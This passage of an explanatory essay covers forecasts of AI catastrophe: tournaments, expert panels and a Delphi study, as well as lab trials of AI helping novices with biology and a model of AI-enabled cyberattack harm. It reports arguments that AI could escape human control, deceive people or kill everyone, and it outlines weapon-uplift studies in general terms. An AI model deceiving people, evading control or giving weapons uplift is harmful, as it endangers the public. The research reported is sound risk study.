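| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
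| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. But the two groups gave almost the same estimate, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there is a long record, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk.

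Much of the debate was about whether AI could kill everyone. Doubters argued that millions of people live in remote places, that humans would defend themselves, and that nobody would hand critical systems to an AI because the risk would be obvious. Others replied that people would hand them over because doing so would be much more efficient, that AI could use pathogens or technologies nobody has thought of, and that it might need to succeed only once. Participants also disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive this century.

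Hardly anyone changed their mind. The AI specialists' median estimate for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the specialists' median went only from twelve times the superforecasters' to eight times. Some of this small movement may have had other causes, such as the news that summer. Readers of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thought the people who left would probably not have moved much.

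Karger, who read along, found some exchanges excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being embarrassed by the facts. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. However, someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous only after 2040 would show the same difference between near and distant forecasts, so that difference shows little about motive.

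The people who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of AI risk. The median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI specialists. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, partly because the top fifth of the specialists was only five people. Superforecasters as a group scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, which is easier in a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

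To find out whether more time would help, the institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger estimated that participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the project. They came to understand each other's arguments but barely changed their estimates.

The two groups agreed on more than one would expect. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when things might go wrong, which is hard to settle soon. The groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would narrow their disagreement, but they expected the best one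 to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap between them.

### The questions that came due

Participants had also made forecasts that could be checked within a few years. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the results, which were embarrassing on the AI questions. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to what happened.

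| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

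Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, the evidence would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1, which is the product of the ratios in the rows. But all four depend on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single result, the evidence favours the experts by only between two and four to one.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also further off on machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. They had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. Over all 38 questions, the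 two groups were about equally accurate.

Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The institute had hoped to use accuracy on the short-range questions to judge whose long-range estimates to trust. If the most accurate participants had mostly given low estimates of AI risk, readers would have had a reason to lower their own. But the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero.

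Even a clear correlation would have been weak evidence, because many of the short-range questions were about unlikely events that then did not happen. People who always expect nothing dramatic do well on such questions, and they would score just as well in the years before a catastrophe.

The results on AI progress also bear on only part of the argument for catastrophe. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The median superforecaster who answered then put extinction by 2100 at 1%, instead of 0.225%. Someone who held both views could give AGI by 2070 a chance of at most

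0.225 / 1 = 22.5%.

Suppose that the surprises of the past few years persuade this person to raise that chance to 90%. Their estimate of extinction rises to about 0.9 × 1% = 0.9%. The AI specialists' medians were 2%, and 6% if AGI arrives. A specialist with those views who also moves to 90% ends up at about 5.4%, ignoring any risk without AGI. The two now agree completely about when AGI will come, yet the specialist is still six times as worried, because they disagree about what happens afterwards, and no benchmark result tests that. (Medians don't have to fit together as one person's beliefs do, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

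More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Who counts as an expert

The institute recruited its experts by writing to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asking them to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who qualified. Karger calls the result a convenience sample and says that some of the experts were younger than people usually imagine experts to be. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI catastrophe as a leading concern.

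The tournament's results can't show how much of the experts' worry comes from self-selection and how much from what they learned about AI.

A survey can start from a defined population instead. AI Impacts, a research group, has several times written to researchers who published at leading AI conferences. That removes the organisers' discretion, but only about 17% of those invited answered in 2022. If a fifth of all researchers are very worried about AI, and the worried ones are three times as likely to reply, they make up

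(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8) = 43%

of the answers. Nobody knows whether the real difference in response rates was anything like this, and it could also run the other way.

People who publish at AI conferences are experts on building AI systems, but whether such a system could defeat humanity also depends on weapons, governments and how people behave in a crisis. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), draws on a wider range of people. It started with 339 experts and is due to collect new forecasts from them roughly every month for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. That mix is sensible for predicting AI's effects on society, but a different one might well have given different answers.

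The panel can show how opinions change because it can ask largely the same people the same question again. It first did so in its eighth round, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains. The ninth round, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophe. The panel forecast whether AI will directly kill more than 10% of the world's population, the threshold from the 2022 tournament, as well as smaller disasters and losses from cybercrime. If those smaller harms happen, they could provide the missing feedback sooner.

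### How the wording changes the answer

AI researchers' forecasts can differ by decades depending on the question. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second date should not be much later than the first.

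Their answers about extinction were just as odd. The median answer was 5% for the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. It was 10% for the chance of this happening because humans could not control AI, although loss of control is only one of the ways it could happen.

The public's answers shifted far more. The institute asked several hundred people online how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the specialists'. It then showed the same people a list of rare events with their true probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The new median was one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. In a later version without the rarest events on the list, several people picked the lowest number shown, perhaps meaning only "very unlikely".

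Karger recounted an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI causing extinction and put the chance at about 15%. People seldom need to distinguish between 1% and one in a million, and most research on forecasting concerns events with middling probabilities. The experiment's list would probably have moved superforecasters and specialists less than it moved the public, because superforecasters handle probabilities much more often and many specialists already had settled views. But when Karger described the experiment in 2024, nobody had tried it on either group. If the list had lowered the superforecasters' estimate by even a hundredth of the factor by which it lowered the public's, it would have fallen from 0.38% to about one in 1.6 million.

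People can also misread a survey question when they interpret its results. LEAP asked its panel what share of panelists would choose each of three descriptions as the best match for AI progress by 2030, and the average expert expected 23% to choose the fastest. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. After a reader pointed out the error, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel.

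### 272 experts and 24 risks

The most alarming recent numbers come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of risk, from false information to weapons, for the following five years.

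The experts rated each risk in two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no measures against AI risks beyond their current ones. In the other, they add pragmatic measures.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. They gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. With pragmatic measures, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The experts thought that users and the public were most exposed to these risks, and that companies developing general-purpose AI, governments and regulators had the most responsibility for reducing them.

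These numbers are far higher than the tournament's, where the AI specialists put catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, but the two studies defined catastrophe differently. The Delphi study required a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy, while the tournament required about 800 million deaths. An economic disruption that killed nobody and cost the United States about 0.3% of a year's output would count only in the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues also report averages rather than medians, so a few very high answers could have raised their figures, as the fifth expert's did in the earthquake example.

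The 24 figures are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks above 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

If the risks overlapped almost completely, the overall figure could be as low as 21.5%. They do overlap to some extent, since an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. A question about the overall risk would have exposed any experts who gave 10% to many risks without noticing what they added up to. The WIPP analysts ran this kind of check on their experts.

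Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. Their forecasts run only to 2030, so they can be tested sooner than the tournament's long-range forecasts. Under business as usual, the experts' answers for those 18 risks imply at least 1.8 catastrophic outcomes on average. If 2030 passes without any, that will be some evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, though people may disagree about which harms AI caused and which scenario the world followed.

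People who repeat such numbers can easily lose the definitions behind them, including who counts as a forecaster. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century. That figure was the median among 29 AI specialists, while the median among the 88 superforecasters was 0.38%.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

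In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government should not act on a probability unless something supports it. They look for three kinds of support.

Forecasters can estimate the chance of an event from a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike by counting earlier ones. For AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions caused by humans, or earlier technological revolutions, but these resemble the case only loosely and support different conclusions. Forecasters can also work from a theory. Physicists can calculate an asteroid's path from laws they have tested many times, but nobody has such laws for how advanced AI and human societies will interact.

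Forecasters' judgment might still deserve trust if they had a good record on comparable questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasters' records come mostly from events that are not rare. A forecaster who says 1% whenever the true probability is one in 10,000 loses almost no points in an ordinary tournament, but that hundredfold error matters enormously for a decision about extinction. The public's answers to the institute's survey suggest that this worry is realistic.

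Karger answers that people who make decisions about AI already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. Legislators who hold hearings on extinction or ignore it have evidently judged whether the risk is big enough to matter. Stating the forecast as a number lets critics dispute it.

An invented example shows how a decision commits people to a view. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, and that a safety programme would remove a tenth of whatever risk there is each year. If p is the yearly risk, the programme is worth its cost when

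0.1 × p × $100 trillion > cost.

The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 averages about 0.03% a year, and the AI specialists' averages about 0.16%.

| Yearly cost of the programme | Worth it if p is above | With the superforecasters' median | With the specialists' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.01% | yes | yes |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | no | yes |
| $100 billion | 1% | no | no |

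Karger is right that a government that rejects the $10 billion programme is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, whether or not anyone says so. But the decision implies only that the government is treating the risk as above or below some threshold, and that threshold depends on guesses about the damage and about how well the programme would work. The decision provides no evidence about whether the actual risk is above or below it.

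Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" and that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The $1 billion programme comes close to this, since both groups' estimates support it, and poor forecasts hardly matter for such policies. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One of their readers, Aryeh Englander, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions make it worse, and that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

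Another reader, Malcolm Sharpe, raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. The forecast probability of an asteroid strike is low partly because people would try to deflect the asteroid. If a government cancelled the deflection mission because the probability was low, the forecast would no longer be accurate. Some participants in the tournament gave low estimates because they expected regulation to work, so their estimates are a poor argument against regulation. The Delphi study's two scenarios partly avoid this problem. Policymakers would learn more from separate forecasts with and without a particular law than from a single overall probability.

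### Belief and plausibility

An expert may give a low probability of AI catastrophe because she has good reasons to expect none, or because she has almost no idea how likely it is. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to tell these cases apart.

As an example, Lohn asks how likely a die is to land on a star when only three of its six faces are visible, one with a star and two blank.

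- The evidence guarantees one star in six faces, so the *belief* in a star is 1/6.
- The evidence rules out only the two blank faces, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6.
- Someone who has to give one probability might assume that the hidden faces are like the visible ones, and say 1/3.

For AI, an expert would divide 100% among three things: C, the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen; N, the strength of the evidence that it will not; and I, her ignorance. Then

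belief = C, plausibility = C + I, and probability = C / (C + N).

An expert who says 25% might mean C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0, in which case she thinks she knows everything relevant and the rest is chance. Or she might mean C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. The formula gives 25% in both cases, but in the second she has hardly any evidence either way, so belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%.

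Lohn applies this to the 22 people in the institute's later debate. The sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% could both be consistent with a belief of 0.05%, if the sceptics saw strong evidence against catastrophe and the concerned group saw hardly any. The two groups would then disagree about how reassuring the evidence is, and debating how AI might kill people would not address that disagreement. Lohn thinks their beliefs probably differed too. To find out, someone would also have to ask them how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, against it.

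The questions are cheap, and the answers would have made the tournament's results easier to interpret. Combining the answers is more troublesome. Suppose that one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another 20%. If the rest is ignorance for both, and their evidence is independent, the combined belief is

1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32.

It is higher than either expert's figure because each adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither offers any against it.

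If the rest of each expert's weight is evidence against catastrophe, the two experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, leaving 0.29 as conflict. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and scales up what is left, so belief becomes 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. *Yager's rule* treats the conflict as ignorance, so belief stays at 0.03 but plausibility rises to 0.32. An analyst can also count each expert as only 30% reliable and move 70% of that expert's weight to ignorance. *Logarithmic pooling*, in the last row, is for experts who have judged the same evidence.

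| What the analyst assumes about the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | either | 0.32 | 1 |
| All evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

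From the same 15% and 20%, an analyst can get a belief from 3% to 32% and a plausibility from 4% to 100%. Lohn admits that the choice of rule can produce strange results and that the experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. The experts have also had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability, and might be worse at estimating them. Reporting an ignorance of 0.996 could easily introduce a new kind of false precision.

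Any hazard that nobody understands is almost fully plausible, even if most scientists would dismiss it. In the policy example, the $100 billion programme is worth its cost if the yearly risk is above 1%. An expert with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% gives the government no clear answer. But if she reported only "25%", the government would approve the programme without learning that she knows almost nothing about the question.

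## Forecasts of AI help with biological harm, tested in a laboratory

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon, but some of the claims behind such forecasts are easier to test. One is that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons. For that to be true, AI systems have to answer questions about the relevant biology accurately, and beginners have to be able to use those answers in a laboratory. Researchers have now tested the first condition with an exam and the second with an experiment. Forecasters still have to judge whether anyone would then cause an epidemic.

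The usual word for such help is *uplift*, meaning how much better a person can do a harmful task with an AI system than without it. Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks also use estimates of uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word because it implies an improvement, and the evidence does not always show one.

### A forecast that was soon out of date

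The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results, which came out in 2025. The median expert gave such an epidemic a 0.3% chance in 2028.

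The Institute then asked how that estimate would change if AI gained any of 13 abilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI could do that. The generalists' answers were similar.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then gave the test to OpenAI's model o3, which matched the best team by April 2025, months after the survey.

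The experts probably misjudged what AI could already do more than how it would progress, because AI must have been close to that level when they answered. Most of them had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, but training in those fields doesn't cover how well the newest AI models do on tests. They may also have overrated the virologists, since specialists got only 21.1% on the test's questions without images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

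People could measure this, like the corrosion temperatures at Yucca Mountain, so it hardly needed an expert's opinion. To its credit, the Institute ran the test because of what the experts had said, as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains.

The result also undermined the 0.3%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI matches the virologists, can give AI at most a

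0.3 / 1.5 = 20%

chance of doing so in time. Once it has done so, that person should say 1.5%. Yet when the Institute put a very similar question to 77 forecasters, after o3's result was known, their median was again 0.3%. Some of them may not have heard about o3, and the two panels may have differed in other ways. It is also possible that people are bad at predicting how a result would change their minds.

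Another pair of the experts' answers is hard to reconcile. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, slightly lower than their estimate if AI did well on an exam, though the first development would be far more alarming. They expected safeguards to undo most of the increase, with the estimate falling to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

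### Eight weeks at the bench

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work in biology. In the summer of 2025, they brought 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

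Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions and worked without human guidance. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each result came from. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

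Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the data are compatible with a true rate with AI from about 2% to 17%. With three more successes, the AI group's rate would have been about 40% higher than the internet group's.

The secondary results look slightly better for AI. None of the tasks showed a significant difference between the full groups, but the AI group did better on four of the five tasks in the study. The biggest difference was on one of the core tasks, which 68.8% of the AI group completed, against 55.3% of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on this task was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant (P = 0.025). That is weak evidence, partly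 because the people who stayed were no longer a purely random sample. The researchers also compared the groups on four tasks. If AI made no difference to any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this striking would be

1 − 0.975⁴ ≈ 10%.

The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group got that far. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent findings would be, because nobody could reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. They estimated that AI improved performance on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 86% probability that it helped at all. AI therefore most likely gave modest help with single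 tasks, but the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### What forecasters had expected

While the trial was under way, the organisers asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives their median predictions of how many people would complete the core tasks, and the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

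| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest off, perhaps because people who do such work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. But they did best at forecasting how much AI *multiplies* success, since their medians imply a factor of 1.3 and the superforecasters' imply 2. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, because the groups were small and their answers varied widely.

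In the Institute's two surveys, experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, and forecasters later overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. If the forecasters had raised their estimates to correct for the first error, they would have made the second one larger. A forecaster who correctly predicts the trial's result has shown some understanding of how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory, but predicting an epidemic also requires knowing who would want to cause one.

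The trial worked like a seed question in Cooke's method, but was unusually close to the question of interest. The 15 people who best predicted its results put the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, at 0.18%, below the overall median of 0.3%. The Institute then told the forecasters the results, and 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

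The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues interpret this as growing consensus, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's results.

Forecasters also said that their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would be 0.7% if a later trial had a more worrying result, with 25% of people succeeding with AI and 5% without it. So they expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk. The link between laboratory results and real outbreaks is untested, and o3's exam score is a reason to doubt that the forecasters would react as they predicted.

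### What the trial could have missed

The trial was too small for the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more people to finish. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By the usual approximation, they would have needed roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

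The models in the trial are also out of date. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems and employs one of the trial's senior authors, notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. SecureBio and the research institute RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the mid-2025 models made consequential errors that the 2026 models no longer make. Part of the participants' failure was therefore due to bad advice. This weakens some people's reading of the trial as proof that beginners would fail because they lack practical skill, which no text can teach.

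After they learned the results, forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues think that future trials could find greater uplift than the first. A repeat with current models could show whether the forecasters had again underestimated how fast AI improves.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. Even completing every task would not have shown that a participant could make a weapon. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, and might be better at using AI than the participants, who had received four hours of training.

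An attacker may also be a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult problem. Such a person could be more dangerous than a thousand people with no laboratory experience, and the trial provides little evidence of how much AI would help an expert. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because skilled people are harder to recruit and success is difficult to define in novel research.

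### More help on paper than at the bench

Researchers have found much larger effects on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI got over 17% of answers right on a range of biology tests, and beginners with only the internet got about 5%. The AI group was therefore about 3.5 times as accurate. The paper reports this as 4.16 times, but that figure is a ratio of odds, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The two groups did about equally well on one test, which required long answers about virology.

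AI can help trained people write better protocols too. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported trials with 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those who had AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 for their written protocols, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet, but none of the protocols was judged fully workable.

Written plans are a step closer to an attack than exam answers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an unreleased Amazon model. The researchers asked 527 people with little training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in writing, with or without the model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

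The researchers set their threshold for "material" uplift before they began. A difference had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, and it had to appear both when people wrote a new plan with AI and when they used AI to revise an old one. The results for biology, from 139 participants, did not meet this threshold. Only the results for radiological attacks did, and Amazon then changed the model and its filters until the model no longer exceeded the threshold in new tests.

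A rule fixed in advance stops a company from explaining away an unwelcome result. But this rule is strict, so a finding of "no material uplift" can still leave room for some uplift. Nobody carried out the plans, so the specialists were themselves estimating the chances of something they had never observed. Such estimates can be wrong, as when virologists expected 30% of beginners to succeed without AI. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the absolute figures, because a specialist who is too generous to every plan will not favour either group.

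### Where developers draw the line

Gupta and colleagues find that most large developers tie their safety measures to thresholds of this kind. The developers usually ask whether AI gives non-experts a material advantage, provides instruction as good as an expert's, and makes success reliable. They differ a good deal in how they measure these, so their results are hard to compare.

Anthropic has one threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel types. In the *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Anthropic judged that the models had reached the lower threshold and, less confidently, that they had not reached the higher one. It releases each such model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the general public gets the form with strong biology safeguards, and that organisations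 doing biomedical research can apply for the other.

The beginners' trial is mainly evidence about the lower threshold. For the higher one, developers rely largely on written work and specialists' opinions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its November model was still below the higher threshold, but doubted that tests like these would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

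The laboratory trial took four people more than a year to set up and run. It cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of developing a leading biology exam for AI. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so METR proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months to check whether the quick tests that companies run on each model can be trusted. The proposal depends on being able to tighten a model's safeguards after its release, so it would not work for a model that anyone can download and keep.

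## A quantitative model of AI-enabled cyberattack

The laboratory trial tested whether beginners could do the bench work, which is one link in the chain from an AI system to a disaster. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, tried to estimate the whole chain for cyberattacks, from an AI system's score on a hacking test to the money victims lose in a year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. The researchers had some data to start from because cybercrime already happens every day.

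Murray and colleagues object that the capability thresholds AI companies rely on do not measure risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the companies' safeguards reduce that risk or whether those safeguards are enough.

### From a test score to a dollar figure

The method has six steps.

1. The researchers choose scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack, and their examples allow 560 combinations. They kept nine, ranging from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state agency that steals aircraft designs. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past.
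2. They split the yearly harm into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They split the chance of success again, into as many as 14 stages from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and assume that an attack fails if any stage fails.
3. They estimate a baseline for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI, using incident reports and statistics from police and security firms. An outside expert reviews each baseline. As a check, they once falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, and he objected to all three.
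4. They pick benchmarks to stand for AI's ability. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-contest problems, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and selected five.
5. Experts estimate each quantity again, supposing that attackers have an AI system that can do a given task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder.
6. The researchers fit a probability distribution to each answer. A computer then draws a value for every quantity and multiplies them, many thousands of times.

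An invented example shows how the quantities combine. Suppose that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 3% succeed, and that a success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly harm is

100 × 20 × 0.03 × $500,000 = $30 million.

If AI raises each of the four quantities by half, the harm rises to about $152 million, roughly five times as much. Errors multiply in the same way, so someone who overestimates all four by half will overestimate the harm about fivefold.

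For the fifth step, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The protocol resembled the elicitations in nuclear safety. Each expert first worked alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and afterwards revised them alone. A scenario with ten quantities and five levels of AI ability needs 50 of these four-part answers from each expert, or 200 numbers, in each round. The work took so long that the nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies.

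For the other eight, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

### What the simulations produced

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and report most results relative to the baseline. With the best AI of October 2025, calculated harm exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for the amateur who diverts payments, because AI could help write personalised emails and gather information about victims. Calculated harm rose further for a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

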